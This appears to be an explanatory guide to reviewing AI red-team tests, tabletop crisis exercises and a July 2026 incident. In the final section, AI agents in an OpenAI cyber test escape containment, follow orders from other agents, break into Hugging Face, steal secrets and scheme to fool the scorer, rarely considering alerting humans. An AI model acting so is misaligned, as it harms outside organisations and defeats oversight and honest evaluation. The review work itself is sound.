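The calculation also assumes that the 200 attempts were independent, but ten testers made 20 each. A tester who begins with a bad idea may spend the afternoon on small variations that all fail for the same reason. Testers also learn from their failures, so the chance of success can change between the first attempt and the twentieth.

Survey researchers have a similar problem when they interview several people from the same household. They estimate how many independent answers the interviews are worth, and a reviewer can use their formula as a rough guide:

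effective attempts = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the total number of attempts, *m* is the number per tester, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between attempts by the same tester. If ρ is 0, a tester's attempts are no more alike than attempts by different people. If ρ is 1, a tester's attempts either all succeed or all fail. The table uses an assumed ρ of 0.2.

| Who made the 200 attempts | Effective attempts | 95% upper bound |
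|---|---|---|
| 200 testers, one attempt each | 200 | 1.5% |
| 10 testers, 20 attempts each | about 42 | about 7% |
| 1 tester, 200 attempts | about 5 | about 46% |

The 0.2 is an assumption, and the company cannot estimate the true figure from a test with no successes because every attempt ended the same way. It could estimate the figure from earlier tests in which some attempts succeeded, or report the bound for several values of ρ. With a ρ of 1, the ten testers would count as ten attempts and the bound would be 26%.

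Recruiting more testers is usually better than asking the same ones for more attempts. Organisers can also reward variety. Singapore's 2024 challenge, for example, gave bonus points for unique successes and for covering several kinds of bias. Such rewards help to find more faults but make the attempts less like those of ordinary users, so a reviewer should not treat the resulting success rate as an estimate of everyday risk.

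### When the same prompt gives different answers

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt. In Singapore's 2026 challenge, an application protected its data on one occasion and disclosed it on another in response to the same prompt. If engineers cannot reproduce a red team's reported success on their first try, the fault may still exist.

If a prompt triggers a fault 10% of the time, a single rerun would miss the fault 90% of the time, and 20 reruns would all miss it about 12% of the time. The engineers would need 29 reruns to have at least a 95% chance of seeing it again. They should report the share of reruns that triggered the fault, such as 3 of 29, instead of labelling it "reproduced" or "not reproduced".

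Reruns of a prompt should use the same system version, settings and safeguards as the original run, and each should start a new conversation containing the same earlier messages. Reruns measure how reliably that one prompt works. If it failed 200 times in a row, reviewers would still learn almost nothing about other prompts, so they should count reruns separately from new attempts.

### Whether red teaming is mostly for show

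In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) found no consensus on what AI red teaming should cover, how to organise it or how to assess the results. They argue that using red teaming as an answer to every regulatory concern "verges on security theater", meaning that it reassures people more than it protects them. They still think red teaming may be valuable, and propose a list of questions to guide future tests.

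Kennedy and colleagues agree that red teaming is "not a silver bullet" but argue that public exercises address two common criticisms of it. A company's own testers may be too similar to one another or too attached to the company's list of harms, and standard lists of harms may be too general for a particular country. Singapore's challenge supports the second criticism. The organisers began with an American benchmark that has no category for caste, and the Indian participants made caste their top priority.

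The defenders have their own interests. Several of the paper's authors work for Humane Intelligence, which helped run the DEF CON, ARIA, Singapore and Defense Department exercises. The DEF CON report also had authors from Cohere and Google, whose models were tested. They said they had worked independently, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*.

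Red teaming cannot show how often a harm occurs in normal use, which is why NIST added field tests with ordinary users. Different test methods can also give quite different results. On a scale where 10 is the highest risk, one ARIA travel application scored 0.72 with fixed prompts and 2.88 with red teamers, while a meal planner scored 6.30 and 3.39 respectively. A company that used only one method could easily have missed the larger problem. These are pilot scores, and *Branching Out* (2025) explains that they do not yet account for measurement uncertainty. NIST also warns against comparing the applications with one another.

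Red-team tests find real problems, as their defenders say, but the critics are right that they offer little reassurance. One confirmed successful attack proves that a fault exists, even if the test was badly organised. A lack of successful attacks proves much less, but it is the result a company most wants to publicise. The reviewer should therefore ask whether anyone wrote down, before the test, what result would delay the launch. If no result could have delayed the launch, the test may still have helped the engineers, but the company should not present it as a reason to trust the release.

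Common standards would make it harder to use red teaming for show. In 2023, CyberScoop called the field "essentially undefined and with few standards". NIST published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations in September 2026, and a public consultation on its draft evaluation framework (2026) closed in October. These documents could make tests easier to compare, though a company can follow a standard procedure and still ignore the findings.

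### Retesting after a fix

Suppose the red team had instead succeeded 12 times in its 200 attempts, and the engineers have since changed the safeguard. The obvious retest is to repeat the 12 prompts that worked. The company does need to do this, but the engineers may have blocked those particular prompts without repairing the underlying fault. A better retest has five steps:

1. Before the engineers start work, the red team gives them eight of the 12 cases and keeps four back. If the new safeguard blocks all eight but only one of the four, the engineers have probably fixed the examples instead of the fault.
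2. The red team repeats all 12 on the version that customers will receive. It runs each prompt many times, because one that used to work 10% of the time will often fail by chance.
3. New testers, who have not seen the old prompts or the details of the fix, make fresh attempts. They get the same time and access as the original team, or the safeguard may look better only because the test was easier.
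4. The testers check other languages and related harms, such as attacks on power stations, in case the fix moved the problem or created a new one.
5. Hospital staff try legitimate requests. If the model now refuses to help them secure their own network, the company has replaced one failure with another.

The number of fresh attempts needed depends on how often the original ones succeeded. If the red team had succeeded only twice in 200 attempts, a second run of 200 with no successes would be weak evidence of improvement, because with an unchanged success rate of 1% this would happen by luck about 13% of the time. The testers would need about 300 attempts to reduce that chance to 5%. If the red team had succeeded 12 times in 200, a rate of 6%, about 50 attempts would be enough. As a rule of thumb, the company can divide 3 by the earlier success rate, and add more attempts if each tester will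 make several.

IMDA and the Defense Department planned to turn their findings into benchmarks, which other organisations could run repeatedly at little cost. Benchmarks are useful for noticing when an old fault returns, but developers can train their models on any questions they have seen, which makes a good score less informative. The company should keep some of its cases private and replace each one once the engineers have seen it.

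## Drawing conclusions from repeated crisis exercises

A red team can repeat an attempt thousands of times, but each run of a crisis exercise needs a roomful of busy people. Organisers who manage to repeat one must decide what it means when several groups say the same thing.

RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that RAND has run hundreds of simulations about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Girven, who co-wrote two of the after-action reports, says the goal is "not prediction but preparedness", but he also calls the runs a "growing empirical base", which raises the question of what they are evidence of.

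### How a session runs

RAND calls the format the Day After. According to Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, a session takes two hours and has four stages:

1. Ten to 16 people take the roles of members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on security. They represent the interests of their post without imitating anyone who has held it. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor.
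2. In the first turn, an expert briefs the group on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future. The players ask questions, discuss courses of action that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and recommend what the president should do.
3. In the second turn, the expert reports that the crisis has changed, usually for the worse, and the players make new recommendations.
4. At the end, the facilitator asks the players to look back and evaluate their first responses. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis or limit the damage.

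Players don't need to prepare, so RAND can run the same scenario with many different groups. The researchers wanted this variety because it is still unclear whose experience will matter most in an AI crisis. The disadvantage is that each player has little time to speak. Twelve people sharing two hours equally would get ten minutes each, and the briefings reduce that further.

It is useful for players to look back on their first decisions, but by then they know how the crisis developed, and hindsight bias will affect what they think of those decisions. Notetakers should keep these later remarks separate from what players said in the first turn.

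### How a remark becomes a recommendation

During the session, a notetaker records the discussion and looks for key issues that the players' decisions depend on, capabilities the players wish they had, and plans that somebody should write before a real crisis ("playbooks"). RAND analysts who watched the sessions then compare the notes from several runs.

Suppose a player says, "I can't recommend anything until I know whether China did this," and the notetaker records the attacker's identity as a key issue. If the group keeps returning to the question, the analysts may list "rapid attribution" as a capability the government should develop, even if no player asked for it, because notetakers also record needs that a discussion only implies. This proposal to spend public money may be a good one, but a reader should be able to find out who made it.

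The three headings also influence the result, because they mostly concern things that are uncertain or missing. If a player says that an existing plan would work, the notetaker has no obvious place to record the remark. A report in this format will therefore almost always contain a list of needs.

### The Robot Insurgency runs

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure such as water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through systems around the world and begun to take over factories, and their motives are unknown.

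The groups were very different:

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

About a third of the 50 participants had worked in government. Everyone in the fourth group was a current or former official, while nine of the 12 people in the third were junior analysts. When Smith and colleagues report that something happened "in all exercises", it happened among both officials and junior analysts, which makes it less likely to be one profession's habit. However, RAND found many participants through their interest in AI or other invitees' recommendations, so all four groups may have shared some assumptions.

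The main finding was that the players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | Role for China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| Rogue AI agents | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents spreading | Essential partner |

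The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so participants in every run suggested investing in faster ways to identify who is behind an AI-enabled attack. They also looked for "no-regret" responses that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots. A government could start on these measures immediately, without waiting for better ways to identify attackers.

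The organisers withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn and invited the players to discuss it, so the players' interest in it is unsurprising. It is more informative that their answers led to incompatible responses. In the background to the first turn, the government was also considering whether to shut down digital systems, so the players' interest in shutdowns is weak evidence that officials would think of them unprompted.

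When the players tried to plan a shutdown, they could not say which systems were most at risk or whether the government could switch them off. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, which was a starting point but less detailed than they wanted. The organisers may have suggested the idea of a shutdown, but the players' difficulty in planning one is still useful evidence that a plan is missing.

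How often an idea came up across runs is a poor guide to its importance. Groups in two runs discussed how the public would react, and only one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the world's telecommunications. All four groups recommended large-scale coordination with companies and foreign governments, which would be difficult without working phones. One group's warning is enough reason to check whether the government has another secure way to communicate.

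Smith and colleagues mention in a footnote that the organisers made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs to "sharpen the discussion", but do not list the changes. Suppose the first group proposed isolating data centres, the organisers added this to the second group's options, and the second group chose it. A reader might think the second group had reached the idea independently, when it had only chosen an option it was given. It is reasonable to improve an exercise between runs, but the organisers should number each version and report which groups received it.

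### What players did and what others concluded

After-action reports tend to mix four kinds of statement: what observers saw players do, what players said they needed, what analysts concluded from both, and "findings" that the organisers had written into the scenario before the exercise. The table gives an example of each from six sets of exercises.

| Exercises | What players did | What they said they needed | What the analysts concluded | What the organisers supplied |
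|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency, 4 runs | Favoured incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed | Faster attribution | The government needs to track how the public perceives threats | An unknown attacker, later revealed as AI agents |
| Viral Uplift, 10 runs | Debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on dangerous actors | Better biological surveillance and early warning | New capabilities and playbooks could improve preparedness | A pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus |
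| Societal Warfare, 7 games | Struggled to agree on attribution and a response in time | More than the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses | Retraining workers would help to protect public trust | A Chinese influence campaign followed by physical attacks |
| Synthesis of 26 games | Proposed immediate and longer-term responses | Capabilities and playbooks for a loss of economic stability and technical control | Some needs matter across five scenarios | AI that advances faster than governance |
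| Germany, the Netherlands and France, 3 sessions | Spent time debating what they were facing | Agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis | Public funding could give governments leverage over AI developers | A government-backed model that criminals exploit |
| Intelligence Rising, 43 games | Never delayed the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns | The study drew on facilitators, not players' requests | Early trust-building and verified treaties offer the best chance of a good outcome | A race with victory conditions, and dice that decide whether the AI is safe |

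RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* is less clear about the source of its recommendations. It presents them in one place as what players felt they would need and in another as what the authors recommend. A short label beside each recommendation would make its source clear.

In the Societal Warfare scenario, China exploits Americans' worries about AI safety and job losses, and the campaign escalates to attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND ran it seven times between June 2025 and April 2026 with former federal officials, law students, academics and its own researchers. Its notetakers used a standard template, which makes the notes easier to compare than free-form ones. The report says players "found" that hostile messages succeeded because the public already distrusted the government and AI companies. This may well be correct, but it is only the players' opinion,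 since they were acting as senior officials and nobody showed the messages to a sample of the public.

The exercises in Europe produced a better finding about behaviour. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the first turn, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the officials had to consider acting against a company that their own government had publicly supported. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anybody could download, so putting pressure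 on FlowGPT's developer was then of little use.

The officials spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis when they could have been responding to them. Observers could see this delay, and a government can act on it by agreeing in advance what counts as a crisis. Such a rule would probably have shortened the delay, though officials could have spent the time arguing over whether it applied.

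Shamir and colleagues also report that specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations "was found more useful" than broad warnings or silence. No hospital or power company received either kind of message, so the exercise did not test this. Similarly, they say international negotiations were too slow during the crisis, but the exercise had two short turns, so the organisers largely determined how much time there was to negotiate.

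The Viral Uplift scenario shows how easily an exercise's premise can shape its participants' priorities. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The participants put biological surveillance and early warning at the top of their list of needs. People who have just spent an hour working through a fictional pandemic are likely to want earlier warning of the next one. If the scenario had begun with a terrorist group asking an AI model for help, they might have put intelligence or limits on models first.

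It is also safer to treat the exercises as ten observations than to count the 119 participants as separate ones, because people in the same room influence one another. One persuasive virologist, for example, could sway a whole group.

RAND has also combined 26 games it ran between June 2025 and February 2026. Two of the five scenarios concerned energy, in Europe and on the Korean Peninsula. The other three were Remote Control, Cyber Surprise, and Business and Civil Society. If players ask for the same plan in a Korean energy crisis and a cyberattack, the plan is less likely to be a product of one scenario. But in all five scenarios AI advances faster than governance, so the games cannot test whether it will, and players who conclude that governments are unprepared are partly repeating that premise.

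### A game with rivals and consequences

RAND's players advise a president for two turns. In Intelligence Rising, teams compete and have to deal with the results of their choices. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) examines a version that normally has two government teams and two company teams. Each turn represents about two years. On its turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides where to put its research effort, and it can keep some of this secret. The facilitator decides what happens, often using dice.

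Reviewers can compare what players said with what they did. Teams playing AI companies spent a lot of time persuading governments that safety mattered, then often cut corners near the end. Across 43 games, no team chose to delay deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that option in almost every game. Many of the players knew a good deal about AI risks, so ignorance is not a convincing explanation.

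The rules may partly explain why players deployed. Teams had victory conditions, and several often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn. A player who waits at that point gives up a chance of winning and may have no later turn in which to benefit. Players also face no real harm if the dice destroy humanity. The result is a good reason to worry about what competition does to people who care about safety, but it does not show that every real company would deploy.

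Gruetzemacher and colleagues usefully list recurring behaviour in a table next to the game rules that bear on it. For example, they link government teams' slow responses to the rule that more advanced AI has larger effects. They also explain that they designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, and they made AI progress in the game faster than their own median estimates. These choices give readers reason to discount the general finding that governments fall behind. There is less reason to discount the observation that some government players were still working on misinformation while companies automated large numbers of jobs or pursued the most advanced AI.

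The record is weaker than RAND's because RAND had a dedicated notetaker in each session, while the Intelligence Rising findings come from three facilitators who had helped design the game and also co-wrote the paper. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games and wrote client reports on about a quarter. Each facilitator listed their own observations before a colleague who had not run any of the games led them in grouping the answers. This was a sensible precaution, but the three had been exchanging lessons for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be.

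The facilitators observed that players acting as the Chinese government took AI safety at least as seriously as those acting for the United States, and the facilitators themselves became more willing to accept China "winning" the race if an agreement protected Western countries' autonomy. But the players came mainly from the United States and Europe, and according to the paper, many felt less comfortable playing Chinese roles. The games are poor evidence of what officials in Beijing would do, because they mostly show how Westerners imagine the Chinese government.

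### What repetition cannot show

Repeated exercises are useful for finding where people get stuck. If officials in several rooms cannot say who has the authority to shut down a data centre, somebody should find out who does. The government does not need to know how often this confusion would arise, because looking up the answer takes almost no effort. Repeated confusion can also come from a fault in the exercise, such as a badly written briefing, so the organisers should check for that first.

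Repeated exercises cannot show how likely a crisis is. All ten Viral Uplift exercises included a pandemic because RAND had written one into the scenario, and further runs would too. Smith and colleagues say they emphasised loss of control over AI because the potential harm is very large, even though it is unclear how it might come about. That is a reasonable way to choose a scenario, but running it many times doesn't show how probable it is. Estimating that requires other evidence, such as records of real incidents and tests of what AI agents can do.

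Even the frequency of players' behaviour is uncertain after a few runs. All four Robot Insurgency groups discussed who was responsible. If they were a random sample of all the groups RAND might have invited, the true share that would discuss it could still be as low as 47% (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), by the same reasoning as for a red-team test with no successes. If ten out of ten groups had discussed it, the lower bound would be 74%. For Intelligence Rising, no delays in 43 games is compatible with a rate of up to about 7% per game. All of these figures also assume that the groups are independent and that the scenario and rules stay the same, and they apply only to similar people playing similar games.

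Agreement among players also doesn't show that a policy works. In the Robot Insurgency runs, every group wanted backups for critical infrastructure. Testing those backups would require switching off the main system and checking whether the hospital still has power. In a tabletop exercise, the facilitator can only say that it does, and in a simulation game the answer may depend on a single ruling.

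The players' recommendations also depend heavily on what they believed before they arrived. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND exercise. In the scenario, China begins a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then an American company claims to have reached it and asks the government for support. Players who thought falling behind China was the greater threat wanted to accelerate American AI or hold back China's. Those who emphasised safety risks were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. An organiser could therefore get a majority for either policy by choosing which players to invite.

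The Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency, Viral Uplift and Societal Warfare reports and the 26-game synthesis cover 53 runs, but RAND says it has done hundreds. RAND may have used many of the others for teaching, or may still be working on them. A list of every run, with its date, scenario and purpose, would also help readers judge whether the published ones are typical.

### Changing one thing at a time

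Running quite different crises, as in RAND's 26-game synthesis, helps to show whether a need is common across crises. But if players behave differently in a European energy crisis than in a cyberattack, the organisers can't tell which of the many differences between the scenarios caused it. To find the cause, they have to keep the story the same and change one part.

Elizabeth Bartels, a policy researcher cited by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, calls exercises of this second kind "alternative conditions" games. One version of Robot Insurgency might name the attacker at the start. If players still argued for an hour about attribution, that would suggest they did not trust the intelligence. Another version might reveal in the second turn that ordinary criminals had exploited a software fault. This would be a useful check on the players' judgement, because the attack in the existing scenario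 always turns out to involve uncontrolled AI agents. A group that shut down data centres in the first turn will therefore probably look wise in the second.

In future runs, Smith and colleagues at RAND may let players identify the attacker quickly, or start from a world in which the government has invested in protecting infrastructure. They may also ask players to criticise ready-made playbooks. The first two changes could show whether a capability alters the discussion. Criticising playbooks will help find steps that people don't understand, but it won't show whether those steps would contain an AI agent.

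### Adding a comparison group

The organisers could not simply compare next year's runs with those from 2025, because people's views may have changed. Officials who have read about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face may find rogue AI agents much more believable. A better design would run both versions over the same few months and assign groups to them by lot. The organisers should also divide the officials and junior analysts evenly between the versions, so that they don't mistake the effect of experience for the effect of the scenario.

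Suppose RAND assigns eight groups this way, so that four can identify the attacker quickly and four cannot. Three of the four without this ability recommend mobilising against China, compared with one of the four with it. This difference could easily be luck. If four of the eight groups would have recommended mobilisation in any case, assigning all eight by lot would produce a split at least this uneven 49% of the time. A split of four to none would occur only 3% of the time.

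With ten groups, as in Viral Uplift, the organisers could give each version to five groups. If five of the ten groups then reached the same outcome, chance alone would split them four to one or more unevenly between the versions 21% of the time. Experiments this small can therefore detect only very large effects. But the sessions take two hours and require no preparation, so an organisation that has run hundreds of them could run a larger experiment.

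The same approach would help explain why no team in Intelligence Rising delayed deployment. The organisers could give half the groups an extra turn after the expected end of the game, so that teams that waited would have time to benefit. If those teams delayed more often, the game's ending was part of the reason. The games averaged four to five hours, so a large experiment would take more effort than RAND's.

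The organisers could form a comparison group without having it play, by giving 12 similar people the scenario on paper and asking each to list what the government would need. If their lists match those from the exercise, the discussion added little to the findings, though the players may still have learned something. If only the players notice that the phones might not work, the exercise was worth running.

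### Having outsiders code the notes

RAND's analysts watched the exercises whose notes they later reviewed. Having attended helps them understand a sarcastic remark or a long silence, but they may also remember the most dramatic session best and look for its themes in the others. Independent coding would reduce this problem. Two people who did not attend would separately read the notes or transcripts and mark each passage according to written rules.

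For a crisis exercise, they could record:

- whether a player did something, asked for something or only implied a need
- whether the facilitator, the briefing or the list of options had mentioned it first
- whether anybody disagreed
- in which runs the subject came up, and in which it did not

The coders could measure their agreement with kappa, as reviewers do for stated aims. If the organisers were comparing two versions of the scenario, they would also remove, as far as the conversation allowed, details that revealed which version a group had played.

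The coding might well shorten the list of findings. "Participants wanted the ability to shut down particular systems" could become "players in all four runs asked about shutting down particular systems, which the briefing had mentioned, and none could name the official who would give the order". The detail about the official is invented, but a government could use a detail like that immediately. The coders cannot recover anything the notetakers left out, so recording the sessions would help, provided the participants agree.

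## Reviewing a test in which AI agents exceeded their limits

In July 2026, a live test caused a real crisis, unlike the invented ones in RAND's exercises. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software. AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) escaped from the test, broke into Hugging Face, and copied private code and data from it.

Reviewing a test like this is harder than reviewing an exercise because the agents may still be running, outsiders need to protect themselves, and the records may be used in court.

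### The order of work after real harm

1. Contain the harm. The people on duty stop the test, cut its network connections and cancel any passwords or access keys the agents obtained.
2. Preserve the records. Before rebuilding anything, they copy the logs and the agents' transcripts to a place the agents cannot reach.
3. Notify those affected. They tell outside organisations what they know so far, even if they cannot yet explain it.
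4. Establish the facts. Reviewers work out what happened and why.
5. Decide whether to resume. Someone who is not running the inquiry makes this decision against written conditions.

The first three steps overlap and can conflict. Rebuilding a server may remove an intruder but also destroy the evidence. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026, OpenAI found on 5 July that agents had taken administrator control of an internal store of software packages. The company took the store offline, preserved its storage and had a replacement running the next day. It later told outside investigators that the switch had erased the messages agents had left there for one another. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch, so a reviewer should ask what the preserved storage still contains.

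Containment can also be too slow. On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored passwords and other secrets and took full control of one of OpenAI's machines. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That seems right, since an unnecessary pause usually wastes only some research time.

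### Two reviews with different questions

OpenAI published its report on 26 August. The other main review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out the same day and concentrated on what the agents did and why. Two researchers from METR wrote it with one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. The post by Greenblatt (2026) on Redwood’s site presents this joint review. Redwood did not write its own, so the post’s agreement with METR is not independent confirmation.

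| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Main questions | What happened, why the safeguards failed and what OpenAI will change | Seven questions about the models, their instructions, actions, reasoning, concealment and collaboration, and the test's own contribution |
| Period | April to July | 26 June to 13 July, with almost all the evidence from 7 July onwards |
| Records | Its own logs and a review of millions of model runs | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
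| Left out | Nearly all the agents' own words, and its staff's reasons for their decisions | Earlier incidents in training, the later break-in at OpenAI, the safeguards, and OpenAI's inquiry and repairs |
| Control of the text | OpenAI | The investigators, but OpenAI could remove any non-public information |

The joint review is 91 pages long and OpenAI's report is 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Despite its length, the joint review is much narrower in scope. It does not explain why OpenAI let the tests continue after a warning, because OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave that question out.

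The investigators' access improved as they worked. OpenAI first gave them two days on its premises and about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. This search would tend to miss agents that used the message board but did not attack anyone. OpenAI then invited them back twice and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. It chose these with a simple search for agents that had used the board. To check whether this set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. Any reviewer who depends on a company's selection of records can run a similar check.

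The investigation had other limits. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI allowed them to quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning. It paid no fee but gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. Wijk and colleagues also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions and say that the report notes anything important that OpenAI removed.

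A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected to OpenAI's terms and called for the access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash. OpenAI seems to have cooperated well on the questions in the joint review. The objection is stronger for the questions OpenAI kept for itself, because nobody outside the company can check those answers.

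### What the test was for and how OpenAI set it up

A reviewer can begin by comparing the test's purpose with its configuration. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that block dangerous requests from customers. This is reasonable as long as the agents cannot leave the test environment. Each agent should have worked alone, without internet access, but all of them could use the same software store. They found one another through it and later found a way out of the environment through it too.

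The tasks came from ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems in which a model must exploit a particular fault in a program and retrieve a flag to prove it succeeded. OpenAI reports that no model has solved 198 of the problems, or 22%. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work. In this test, agents therefore had problems that may have been unsolvable and plenty of time to look for another way to pass.

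Wijk and colleagues cite a higher estimate from ExploitGym's creators, who think that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. If both figures count the same thing, models must have "solved" some impossible problems. This may be because OpenAI's scoring did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, even though agents had instructions to use only the specified fault. Neither review makes this connection.

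Within hours of finding the board, agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing it. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have submitted those flags and received perfect scores. They held back because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them. The test was therefore a poor measure of the models' ability even before anyone at Hugging Face was harmed.

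Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports a comparable problem at Anthropic, which disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. When the company has set up a test wrongly, a reviewer should establish whether the agents could tell that their targets were real before concluding that they ignored a limit.

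### What the agents' instructions were and what they did

The next step is to compare the agents' decisions with their instructions, much as the decisions were compared with stated aims. This is fairly easy here because many agents wrote that they were going too far. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

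There were exceptions. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part. Another proposed to the board that it email a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, but dropped the idea when a third agent vetoed it as social engineering (tricking people into giving access). However, all of this took place on a system that agents had already broken into. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried.

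A reviewer also has to establish whose instructions the agents were following. Once on the board, they received assignments from other agents, some of which were directing hundreds of agents. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an approved tool, and they may have treated these messages as legitimate orders. That would affect the remedy, though it would not excuse the attack. Repeating the original instructions more firmly may not help much if an agent later accepts different ones from an unknown sender.

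The number of agents that joined the attack needs a denominator, just as a red team's successes do.

| Group | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|
| 533 agents active on the board for at least four hours before the attack | Over 90% |
| About 1,200 agents that used the board at any time in the period | About 700, or 58% |
| Tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched | At most a few per cent |

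The first figure is the most alarming and probably the most useful, because it suggests that an agent that found the board was very likely to take part. The last figure shows that most agents never found it.

The UK AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of its own tests, so 8% of runs had a problem. Dividing 19 by 122 would give 16%, but that counts some runs more than once. Neither figure is comparable with those in the table, which counts agents joining one particular attack rather than test runs. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later said the institute's incident was separate from the one at Hugging Face.

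### An agent's written reasoning as evidence

Models like these write out a chain of thought, a text in which they work through a problem before and between actions. Such a record would be very useful to investigators of a human break-in, but a model can act for reasons that do not appear in it. Words such as "wanted" and "believed" are shorthand for patterns in what the agents wrote and did.

The two reviews use this evidence to reach somewhat different conclusions about motive. OpenAI says that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the main motive was to learn how the scorer worked, so that the agents could fool it. They had AI systems label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

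- 97 showed interest in the scorer.
- 89 showed interest in solutions or in records of earlier attempts.
- For about 60, understanding the scorer seemed to be the main motive, and for about 30 it was finding solutions or those records.

Most agents evidently had both motives, so the disagreement is about which mattered more, but it still has practical consequences. If agents only wanted answers, OpenAI could remove the answers from places they might reach, but if they wanted to fool the scorer, that would leave the main incentive in place.

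The agents' actions support Wijk and colleagues' interpretation. The board already had a way to produce the flags, and an agent that wanted only a correct flag could have submitted one and finished. Instead, agents spent days looking for a way to make their flags look legitimate. Some also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances and sent the results to the others, which fits their written claims that they wanted to help their peers. A reviewer should check that an agent's actions fit its stated motive before accepting that motive.

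Hugging Face gave its own account as the target of the break-in. Adrien Carreira, who worked on its technical review, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was finding out what it could do, according to Fortune (2026). His evidence is valuable because Hugging Face kept its own records, but those records can show how cautiously an intruder acted much better than they can show what it intended.

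Readers have good reason to be careful with the reasoning in the joint review. The investigators had to paraphrase many passages and were unsure what some of them meant. Most transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, to search and summarise them. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding label, but the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis suggested that the first may have overstated the concern. Wijk and colleagues say they found no instance of deliberate deception by their AI assistants but cannot rule it out. Having another company's model label a sample of the transcripts would be a useful check.

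The absence of a thought is even weaker evidence. The investigators found very little reasoning about hiding from humans, but they warn that their searches could have missed rare or more serious examples.

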